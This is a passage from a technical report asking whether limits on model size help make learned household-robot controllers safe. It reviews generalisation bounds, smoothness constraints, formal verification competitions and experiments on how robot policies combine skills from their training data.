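Two older measures of complexity have the same problem. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Large image networks can fit random labels perfectly, so error bounds based on either measure are useless for them, yet the same networks recognise real photographs.

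Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that what matters is what a model learned, whereas these measures count what it could have learned. Accounting for this takes a small change to the proof. Instead of treating all policies equally, the developer gives each one a weight $P(h)$ before seeing any data, with weights that sum to at most one. The term $\ln|H|$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$. If policies with short descriptions get more weight, the penalty depends roughly on the size of the compressed file, so a huge network that compresses well counts as simple. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% for an image classifier with millions of parameters.

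Wilson also opposes hard limits on what a model can represent. In one demonstration, he fitted curves to between 10 and 100 data points. A 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its higher-order terms matched or outperformed both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whether the underlying pattern was simple or complicated. The penalised curve used its extra flexibility only when a simpler curve fit the data poorly. A cap on parameters removes that flexibility even when the task requires it.

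A cap on parameter count might even produce more complex models, in the sense of models with longer descriptions. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) measured description length by having a "student" model generate candidates for its own training data and a "teacher" model choose among them. The student's description consists only of those choices, which take few bits to encode when the two models agree. At equal performance, larger models had shorter descriptions, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold.

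This evidence comes from text and image models, and the guarantees concern prediction errors, not injuries. The measure would also be awkward to use in regulation, because an inspector would have to rerun the training to compute it.

Even compressed to about one bit per parameter, roughly the rate Qiu and colleagues found for efficiently trained language models, the 7-billion-parameter robot model would need 67 billion trials. Language models can meet the equivalent requirement because they train on around 20 tokens of text per parameter, but nobody has 20 robot trials per parameter.

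### Guarantees for learned robot policies

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea of weighting policies in advance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing the training environments. Training then produces a new distribution $P$, from which the robot draws its policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $N$ training environments,

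$$C_{\text{true}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $C$ is the average cost, such as the collision rate, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. A model can therefore have any number of parameters and a small penalty, as long as training doesn't move it far.

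*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied this to a simulated ground robot steering between 20 and 40 cylinders. The robot had 50 possible policies. With 100 training environments, the method guaranteed with 99% confidence that the collision rate was at most 17.8%. With 10,000 environments, the bound fell to 9.6%. The actual rate, estimated from 100,000 new environments, was between 8% and 9% in both cases.

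They then replaced the 50 fixed policies with a continuous range of policies defined by ten adjustable numbers. With 100 environments, the guarantee worsened to 22.4%, but the actual collision rate fell from 8.7% to 7.5%. A regulator comparing only the guarantees would have picked the robot that crashed more often.

Their second test used a neural network to grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the robot had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the complexity penalty picked up about 78%, so the penalty probably helped a little. Most of the network came from an existing image model, and training adjusted only the last three layers. The image model was fixed before the robot data came in, so it added nothing to the penalty, although a cap on parameters would have counted all of it.

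They also flew a small drone around obstacles. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and 18 of 20 real flights succeeded. That result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system in the room supplied simulated readings.

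More recent work applies the idea to diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into movements step by step. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a PAC-Bayes penalty raised success rates, especially when there were few demonstrations. The penalty is useful for training but doesn't certify safety, because the bound covers errors in predicting the noise added to recorded actions rather than failures of the robot. In a test of pushing a T-shaped block, the team also gave the KL term only a ten-thousandth of its full weight, so the quantity they minimised was no longer a valid bound.

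### Limiting what a policy uses

Another kind of limit applies to how much of the sensor information a policy uses. An information bottleneck forces the policy to act on a summary of its observations, and training penalises the summary for containing more information than the task needs. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, minimise

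$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \sum_t I(x_t;\tilde x_t)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the true state $x_t$ and the summary $\tilde x_t$, and $\beta$ sets how much performance matters by comparison.

In one simulation, a robot had to stop at a point between a wall and a lava pit. An ordinary policy drove straight there. The bottleneck policy drove into the wall first, wherever it started, and then moved back a set distance, so it hardly needed its position sensor. With an accurate sensor, the bottleneck policy did slightly worse, with an average penalty of 36 against the ordinary policy's 31. With a very noisy sensor, the ordinary policy's penalty rose to 172 and the bottleneck policy's only to 37.

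A simulated ball-catching robot showed the same trade-off. In training conditions, the bottleneck policy missed the ball by 18 cm on average and the ordinary one by 9 cm. With heavy image noise, the bottleneck policy missed by 27 cm and the ordinary one by 1.9 m. The bottleneck policy also did better against six of seven unfamiliar backgrounds, though with one of those it still missed by 1.2 m. In a third test, grasping a mug, it performed better than the ordinary policy with new angles but no better with new positions, which do matter for the task.

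Both policies in each test had networks of the same shape, so a cap on size could not have told them apart.

The method poses a safety risk because it teaches the robot to ignore whatever doesn't affect the cost. If the cost covers only catching the ball, the robot learns to ignore a child standing in the way. Similarly, a robot whose strategy includes driving into the wall could hit someone leaning on it.

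### Smoothness limits

A smoothness limit restricts how sharply a policy's actions can change with its observations. A policy $\pi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for any two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$,

$$\|\pi(o_1)-\pi(o_2)\| \le L\,\|o_1-o_2\|$$

A robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and slows down as a hand comes near, using a distance sensor that can be wrong by 2 cm. $L$ is the most the commanded speed can change per metre of measured distance. With $L = 10$ per second, the sensor error changes the commanded speed by at most 0.2 metres per second, and with $L = 2$ per second, by at most 0.04 metres per second.

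The drawback is that the arm must start slowing much earlier. With $L = 10$ it can go from full speed to a stop over 10 cm of measured distance, but with $L = 2$ it needs 50 cm. In a busy kitchen, it would move slowly for much of the day. At $L = 0$ the sensor would have no effect on the arm's speed.

Using one constant as a global limit can prevent a policy from reaching the best solution, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes setting a separate limit for each situation as infeasible, and instead penalises sharp changes during training. The penalty reduces jitter, which can break a robot, but it only encourages smoothness. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish constraints that training encourages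 from those that always hold and those that hold with a stated probability.

Developers can also build in a strict limit on how much a network can stretch its input. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes dividing each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch its input. If no layer stretches anything, neither does the whole network. An inspector could check this from the parameters, which nobody can do for "narrowness". However, the layer-by-layer limit can be far stricter than necessary. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that computing exactly how much the whole network can stretch its input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

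Smoothness helps against sensor errors and jerky movements, but it does not stop a robot from doing something dangerous, such as pouring ammonia into bleach.

### When the guarantees stop applying

The assumption most likely to fail is that test conditions match use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally requires the test environments to be independent draws from the distribution of real environments in which the robot's performance matters. If a company tests in its own show kitchens, the guarantee covers only show kitchens. This matters a great deal for vision-language-action models because, according to *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), most of them still generalise poorly to new objects, instructions and combinations of tasks.

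Majumdar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the KL divergence between the real conditions and the training conditions is below a known limit, a weaker guarantee still holds. They trained their simulated robot among mostly narrow obstacles and tested it among wider ones. With 5,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the actual rate about 92%. But this guarantee requires knowing the limit in advance. If homes contain anything that could never have appeared in training, such as a bleach bottle refilled with ammonia, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

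The independence of robot data is also easy to overstate. A robot that runs at 50 steps a second records 180,000 steps in an hour, but if each task takes a minute, that is only 60 trials, perhaps all in one kitchen with one operator. In reinforcement learning, each step depends on the one before. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that accounts for this dependence, using the time it takes for the system's starting state to have little effect on its current state. The bound covers average reward, so it is relevant to safety only to the extent that the reward reflects safety.

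An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed or how severe they are. A 1% rate could mean that every household has an occasional mishap, or that one household in a hundred has a robot that fails every time. It could also give a dropped spoon the same weight as a release of toxic chloramine gas.

Attackers don't pick situations at random. If a robot does something dangerous in response to one instruction in a million, most owners will never come across that instruction, but a hijacker can search for it and needs to find it only once.

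## Formal verification and the size of learned controllers

A proof that covers every possible instruction would catch the one in a million that makes a robot act unsafely, which years of testing could miss. This is probably the best technical reason to prefer small controllers, because researchers can use existing tools to prove things about small networks that nobody can yet prove about a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model. But size is only one factor in whether a proof succeeds, and sometimes a minor one.

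### How a proof works

A proof needs a property and a range of inputs. For example, it might show that the commanded speed stays below 1.5 metres per second for every sensor reading between −1 and 1. It guarantees nothing for readings outside that range. If the property concerns what the robot does, and not just what the network outputs, the proof also needs a mathematical model of the robot.

Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a toy controller with two such units, which turns a sensor reading $x$ into a forward speed:

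$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each term separately. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie in $[0-1, 2-0] = [-1, 2]$. This range is too wide to prove the speed limit. It includes 2 because interval arithmetic handles the $x$ in each term as a separate variable, while an actual speed of 2 would require the same $x$ to be 1 in the first term and at most 0 in the second.

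Splitting the input range at $x=0$ solves the problem. Below zero, the second term vanishes and $f(x) = x+1$, which runs from 0 to 1. Above zero, $f(x) = (x+1) - x = 1$. Each piece is linear, so its endpoints give its exact output range. The true output range is therefore $[0,1]$, so the robot never breaks the limit.

Only one unit needed a split, because $x+1$ is never negative here. If $k$ units are undecided, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative, there are up to $2^k$ pieces to check. With 300 undecided units, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ pieces.

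Good tools therefore put off splitting for as long as they can. They enclose each undecided unit between two straight lines. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and at least $\alpha x$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting these gives

$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the upper bound still reaches 2, but with $\alpha = 1$ it is exactly 1, which proves the speed limit without splitting. The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes throughout a network and splits units only when the bounds are still too loose.

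### Worst cases and aircraft networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This is because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the network has one such unit per clause, and a few more to force every input to be 0 or 1, the total can be zero exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly too.

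Nobody knows whether such a method exists, because P versus NP is unresolved. NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases, and a network trained to steer a vehicle need not be one of them. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable to verify. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100.

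Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. One property they checked is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

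Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions in the set with a limit of 116 seconds for each, and α,β-CROWN answered many in about two seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter, so a network small enough to verify completely can still violate the properties it is checked against.

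### What the tools could prove in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results on six sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | What could vary | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | five numbers about two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every pixel, by 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
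| Taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | position, heading and two numbers for the surroundings | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel, by 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A 7-billion-parameter VLA is about 50 times the size of VGG16, which might not sound hopeless. But VLAs are usually transformers, and the largest vision transformer in the table is about 92,000 times smaller than the VLA. Its designers had already cut the number of layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier, and these transformers classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 questions undecided. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had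 removed most cases with known counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a false proof.)

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a similar approach to a much larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2. The 2026 paper checks whether the model's next word stays the same under small changes to its input. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It relies on a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because the smaller value had allowed false certificates. Random tests then found no more errors, but they don't prove that none remain.

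π0.7 would pose a further difficulty, since a proof would have to cover all the random numbers that its action expert can start from and follow them through all five passes.

The input ranges in these proofs can also be tiny. In the indoor object recognition set, which is meant for robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves when somebody shuts a door.

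A network's size is a poor guide to how hard proofs about it will be. The competition includes a comparison between image classifiers and wider versions of the same design. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 questions per network. For pixel changes of 2/255, widening the network raised the number of undecided questions from 658 to 1,433. Ordinary accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images with a proved correct answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, widening made almost no difference, with 134 questions undecided before and 132 after. A cap on width would therefore have made proofs easier only in the first case.

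Even networks that behave identically on every input can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter turns a network into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. If a rule required a proof within a set time, one controller could therefore pass while an identically behaving one failed.

A regulator would also have to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They suggest eventually requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check. Vibecheck came second and had no such errors. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, so verification tools may now improve faster than they used to.

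### Proofs about a moving robot

Most VNN-COMP questions concern a single output of a network. In a closed loop, small errors in the calculation can grow at every step.

Suppose a robot is up to 1 metre to either side of its path, and its controller corrects half the error at each step. Interval arithmetic adds a position in $[-1, 1]$ to a correction in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ as if the two were unrelated, and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps, the calculated error is up to 58 metres, but the true error is at most a millimetre.

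Better methods track how the correction depends on the position, but the problem returns with more complicated machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for proofs about whole systems, in which four tools attempted 12 tasks. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs.

No tool solved the task of docking a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that depends on distance. The controller looked stable in simulation, but when the tool CORA calculated everywhere the spacecraft could be during the 40-second approach, that region grew out of control. Only CORA solved the task of balancing a pole on a cart with 50 corrections a second, and only after the range of starting positions and speeds was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. For a small drone, CORA finished in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took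 nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range a hundred times narrower in each dimension.

For comparison, π0.7 goes through 120 to 200 rounds of observation and action in a one-minute chore, often handling soft objects that are much harder to model than a drone.

A smaller network would not necessarily have helped with these tasks. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), which uses the same competition's benchmarks, most of the error that matters comes from the model of the machine, not from the network. The first pass left only seven of a steering controller's 500 neurons undecided. At most $2^7$, or 128, combinations remained instead of $2^{500}$, so removing neurons would gain little.

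How developers train the controller can make a much bigger difference. In one ARCH-COMP task, a robot drives around an obstacle to a goal using either of two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, each training update took account of a set of nearby states instead of a single state.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets of states |
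|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no result | 33 seconds |

A regulator who wanted provable controllers would do better to ask for this kind of training than to count parameters.

The result of a proof can also depend on what it assumes about the world around the controller. In another task, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends towards it at 22.5 feet per second, while a set of small networks advises the pilot. The tools can prove that the aircraft keep a safe distance for the next ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the aircraft come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Sasaki and colleagues report both results for the same networks. A proof about a household robot would need similar assumptions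 about how everyone near it behaves, including young children.

Verifying a robot with a camera also requires a model of what the camera will see. The taxiing aircraft in the earlier table steers by camera, so its designers attached an image generator to the controller. Four numbers determine each picture, which makes the proof manageable. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and those may well not include a dog on the taxiway.

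### Controllers designed for proof

Instead of verifying whatever network training happens to produce, developers can build a controller so that a proof will be easy.

One option is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the sensor readings and ends in an action. A tree with 1,000 endings has 1,000 pieces to check, whereas a network with 1,000 undecided units could have $2^{1000}$. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a method that trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it. VIPER works like DAgger, with the network as the expert, but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, so that the tree's limited number of tests is used on the decisions that matter.

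The result was a decision tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. But these tasks have only a few inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. A tree that tests one pixel at a time would be very poor at recognising an object such as a towel in an image.

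Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, keep the neural network but make it simple in the one place where the proof needs it. Suppose that a robot arm must not cross a flat boundary. The method marks out a buffer zone just inside the boundary and forces the network's output to be a linear function of the robot's state throughout that zone. Let $v(s)$ be the speed at which the robot approaches the boundary from state $s$, and suppose that within the buffer $v$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from some linear function $g$. The developer then checks that

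$$v(s) \le -2\varepsilon \quad \text{at every corner of the buffer}$$

Therefore, $g$ is at most $-\varepsilon$ at the corners. A linear function on such a zone is largest at a corner, so $g$ is at most $-\varepsilon$ everywhere in the buffer, and $v$ is at most zero. The robot cannot move closer to the boundary while it is in the buffer, however complicated the network is elsewhere.

The method worked on a simulated robot arm, where its developers report that it clearly outperformed earlier approaches. It doesn't require the equations of the robot's motion, but it does require a value for $\varepsilon$, and if that value comes from experiments, the guarantee is only as accurate as the estimate. The robot also loses some freedom near the boundary, where its controller is limited to simple behavior. A box-shaped buffer with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, so there are 128 to check for the angles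 of a seven-jointed arm, but far too many for a camera image.

Developers can also include possible safety violations in the training objective. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) did this in *Failing with Grace* for a simulated rectangular robot that drives between two rooms. They divided the robot's possible positions and orientations into thousands of cells. For each cell, they calculated a box containing everywhere the robot could be one step later, then penalised the network for any part of that box outside the safe region. Cells far from a wall could stay large, which cut the number of cells by 50–60% compared with a uniform grid.

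They trained three networks this way. The volume of possible next states outside the safe region fell by 85%, 54% and 31%, while the error in matching the demonstrations rose by 6–7%. The smallest network had the 31% reduction, and a larger one with the same minimum cell size had the 85% reduction. The two used different penalty weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no evidence that a smaller network is easier to make safe.

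None of the three networks became provably safe. Vlantis and colleagues instead give bounds on where the robot might break the rules in its next step, and by how much. These bounds could be useful when the risk is scraping a wall, but much less so when it is driving down a staircase.

### Defining "safe" in a home

All these proofs use properties written as inequalities between numbers. "The speed stays below 1.5 metres per second" is easy to write this way, but "the robot never pours ammonia into bleach" would need a formula for which camera images show ammonia, and nobody has one. A developer could train a second network to recognise the ammonia bottle, but the proof would then assume that this network is always right.

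Limiting a controller's size doesn't make safety easier to define, because verifying a network with a thousand parameters requires the same definition of a safe kitchen as verifying one with 7 billion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scalability and the limited range of properties that people can express as current challenges for neural network verification. In 2026, VNN-COMP adopted a richer format that can compare several networks or several uses of one network, but its properties still have to describe numbers.

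One set of problems in the competition is meant to capture meaning. It tests whether small classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, recognise requests such as a person asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers collected rephrasings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier labelled every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

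The 418 proofs cover only the small classifier, so they apply to a new rephrasing only if the language model places it inside the box. The counterexamples are hard to interpret because most points in such a box probably don't correspond to any sentence. A robot that must recognise dangerous instructions would face both problems, with pictures as well as words.

Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that large neural networks are intrinsically unreliable, because nobody can make a usable theory of how billions of parameters produce an output. He holds that passing a test shows only that the network passed that test, and that no one can deduce anything general about a whole set of inputs. The VGG16 proofs contradict this, since each covers every picture in its range for a network with 138 million parameters.

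Worden is more convincing about what a safeguard would need to contain. He wants to enclose the network in a provable guardrail that includes a model of the world, and argues that the model must cover people as well as physics. A physics model could predict the path of a knife as the robot hands it over, but not whether this person should have a knife. The closest either competition comes to modelling human behaviour is the pilot who picks from a short list of accelerations.

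Engineers can still prove some useful things about a household robot, such as a maximum speed near people or a region the arm never enters. A separate safety filter may be easier to verify for these properties than the learned controller. But such proofs would not prevent the accident at the sink.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, but this progress with ordinary software may not extend to learned controllers.

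Ordinary code has several advantages over a learned controller. Some of its most valuable properties, such as never crashing with a memory error, mean much the same for every program, so nobody has to redefine them for each new setting. Programmers also divide code into functions with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one function at a time, while a network's parameters aren't grouped by known purpose. When a proof fails because of a bug, someone can often correct a few lines, but a developer who finds a dangerous output in a network usually has to retrain it and start the proof again.

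AI could well prove that the software running a robot's model never crashes. Such a proof would be useful, since a robot that stops while carrying a pan of hot oil is dangerous. But the proof would hold for any model parameters, including ones that make the robot pour ammonia into bleach.

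## Experiments on what robots combine from their training data

If nobody can prove that a large model will never make a robot pour ammonia into bleach, a regulator might try to stop the model from learning how. Deleting recordings of that accident would achieve little, because the training data probably contains none. The danger is stitching, in which the model combines parts of recordings that may each be harmless into a harmful action. A rule on combining data would have to prevent harmful combinations and preferably allow useful ones.

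### How stitching works

Suppose one recording shows a robot moving a cup from a table to a counter, and another shows a robot moving a cup from the counter to a shelf. A policy that learns from both may be able to move a cup from the table to the shelf, even though no recording shows the full movement, because the first movement ends where the second begins.

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything on a robot, can find this route by arithmetic. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

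$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the reward is 1 for reaching the shelf and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second recording gives "counter to shelf" a value of 1. "Table to counter" then gets $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, although the cup never gets near the shelf in that recording. These values favor carrying the cup from the table to the counter and then to the shelf.

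A VLA trained by imitation doesn't compute such values, but it can still make the join when asked for the counter and then the shelf, and sometimes when asked only for the shelf.

Joining two skills can also fail. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) states that a join is reliable only if each skill starts in a state from which its policy succeeds. If the first movement leaves the cup on its side, but every recording of the second starts with the cup upright, the robot may fail at the second movement. Such failures probably prevent some harmful combinations today, but they are a poor safeguard because developers are working hard to make robots cope with awkward starting positions.

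The number of possible joins grows much faster than the number of recordings. If 50 recordings end at the counter and 50 others start there, they form 2,500 pairs. An inspector could watch and approve all 100 recordings without considering any of these pairs.

### Adding and withholding sources

Developers have combined data sources on purpose for years. RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind, used knowledge from web text and pictures to control robots. In the same year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many kinds of robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind technical report, credits the pooled data with improving vision-language-action models (VLAs), but notes that few demonstrations had shown a robot performing a task found only in another robot's data.

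The most thorough test of what each source contributes comes from Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. The baseline learned only from 523 hours of recordings of the two-armed robot used in the tests. Other policies also learned from one or more of these:

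- pictures with questions and answers, many about where objects are
- written descriptions of the robot recordings
- 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 other robot setups, taken from Open X-Embodiment
- videos of people handling objects
- robot movements compressed into short codes

The simulated tests had 13 tasks from the training data and 8 new ones, each with 50 attempts under normal conditions and 50 with changes such as different lighting and textures. One type of new task was close to pure stitching. The training data showed object A being placed on C and object B on D, and the robot then had to place A on D.

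No source had a statistically significant effect on the familiar tasks. On the new tasks, the question-and-answer pictures, the written descriptions and the other robots' recordings all helped, but the compressed codes did not help significantly. A policy trained on all the useful sources succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement over the baseline. In real pick-and-place tests, with 45 attempts in each of three settings, it completed 69.4% of the task on average, a 45.3% improvement.

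A developer who had to withhold one of these sources might therefore notice no loss on the tasks in the training data. The robot would do worse on new tasks, which is partly the aim of a rule against stitching. But those tasks include telling fruit from vegetables and finding the "red food", and a kitchen robot needs that sort of ability to tell one cleaning product from another. Training on robot data alone also weakened the underlying model's general understanding of pictures and language. Such a robot would probably be worse at reading a warning label, but this is an inference, since none of these tests involved a hazard.

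The question-and-answer pictures helped even when a policy learned from them first and then trained only on robot data. A rule about what may go into a single training mixture would miss this combination. To catch it, the rule would have to cover everything the model had ever learned from, including the data behind any older model it started from.

A rule would also have to define what counts as a source. Lin and colleagues used videos of people in two ways. Turning the videos into movement codes didn't help once there was plenty of robot data, but having a language model describe many of the same videos clearly did. It is unclear whether a ban on training robots on home videos would cover written descriptions of them.

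Data sources can partly replace each other. The three most useful all paired pictures with language, so withholding one may reduce performance less than its separate result suggests. But the sources weren't fully interchangeable, because performance kept rising as the team added more. The team added them in a fixed order, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the final policy would perform without any single source.

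Even bad recordings can be useful for training. Ai and colleagues divided their laundry data by speed and quality, and trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. When each recording was labeled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings. Without the labels, the extra data could make the robot perform worse. A rule that allowed only expert demonstrations would therefore limit performance for developers who label their data well.

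### Counting the connections

A list of sources says little about which movements the recordings connect. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, published in November, treat a dataset as a graph. Each state, such as "cracker box in the large tray", is a point, and each recorded change from one state to another is an arrow. Their measure, connected behavioural coverage, is the number of different arrows:

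$$\mathrm{CBC} = \big|\{(u,v) : \text{some recorded segment goes from } u \text{ to } v,\ u \ne v\}\big|$$

Each distinct change counts only once, however often it is repeated. In the simulated packing task, the cracker box could be on the table or in any of three trays, so 12 changes of location were possible. Ordinary demonstrations contained three of them.

To get more, the team had an adversary interfere repeatedly in each recording session while an operator tried to finish the task. The adversary might take a packed item out of its tray and put it back on the table, and the operator would carry on from there. In simulation, a program did the interfering. This raised the number of arrows for the cracker box from three to seven, with the same four states.

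The team then trained π0.5 further on one dataset or the other. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

| Test | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated packing, tasks from training | 171 of 400 | 222 of 400 |
| Simulated packing, new tasks | 376 of 600 | 475 of 600 |
| Real robot, taking apart interlocked LEGO | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Real robot, taking apart a double LEGO structure | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
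| Real robot, packing groceries | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Real robot, folding trousers | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Real robot, folding T-shirts | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The advantage doesn't come from having more data. With 5.2 hours of each kind, the success rate on new simulated tasks was 69.3%, against 58.7% for ordinary demonstrations. With very little data, ordinary demonstrations did better, at 16.5% against 6.0%. Neither policy got above 16% on the hardest rearrangement tasks.

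Two datasets can look nearly the same in content and still produce robots with very different abilities, which is a problem for regulators. The two real packing datasets shared 82 states, but the adversarial recordings had 121 arrows between those states, compared with 72 in the ordinary recordings. A rule that listed permitted objects and places would not distinguish the two datasets.

A rule could limit the arrows instead, but much of their benefit is that they help robots recover from mistakes. In one test with a jar lying on its side, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations kept repeating the same failed grasp. The policy trained with the arrows lifted the jar, dropped it, then gripped it differently and packed it. Limiting the arrows might make a kitchen robot less able to combine two chemicals, but it might also make the robot less able to deal with a bottle it had knocked over.

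An inspector who searched the packing graphs for a path to a dangerous state would miss dangers that come from combining objects, because the graphs follow one object at a time. A graph of that type can show bleach going from bottle to sink and ammonia going from bottle to sink, but not that both are in the sink together. Finding that danger requires tracking both at once. For 100 objects that can each be in five places, tracking them separately takes 500 states, but tracking them jointly takes $5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$.

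### Skills that move between robots

One restriction is to withhold from the training data all recordings of a particular robot doing a particular task. Several teams have tested something close to this, usually to demonstrate what their models can do.

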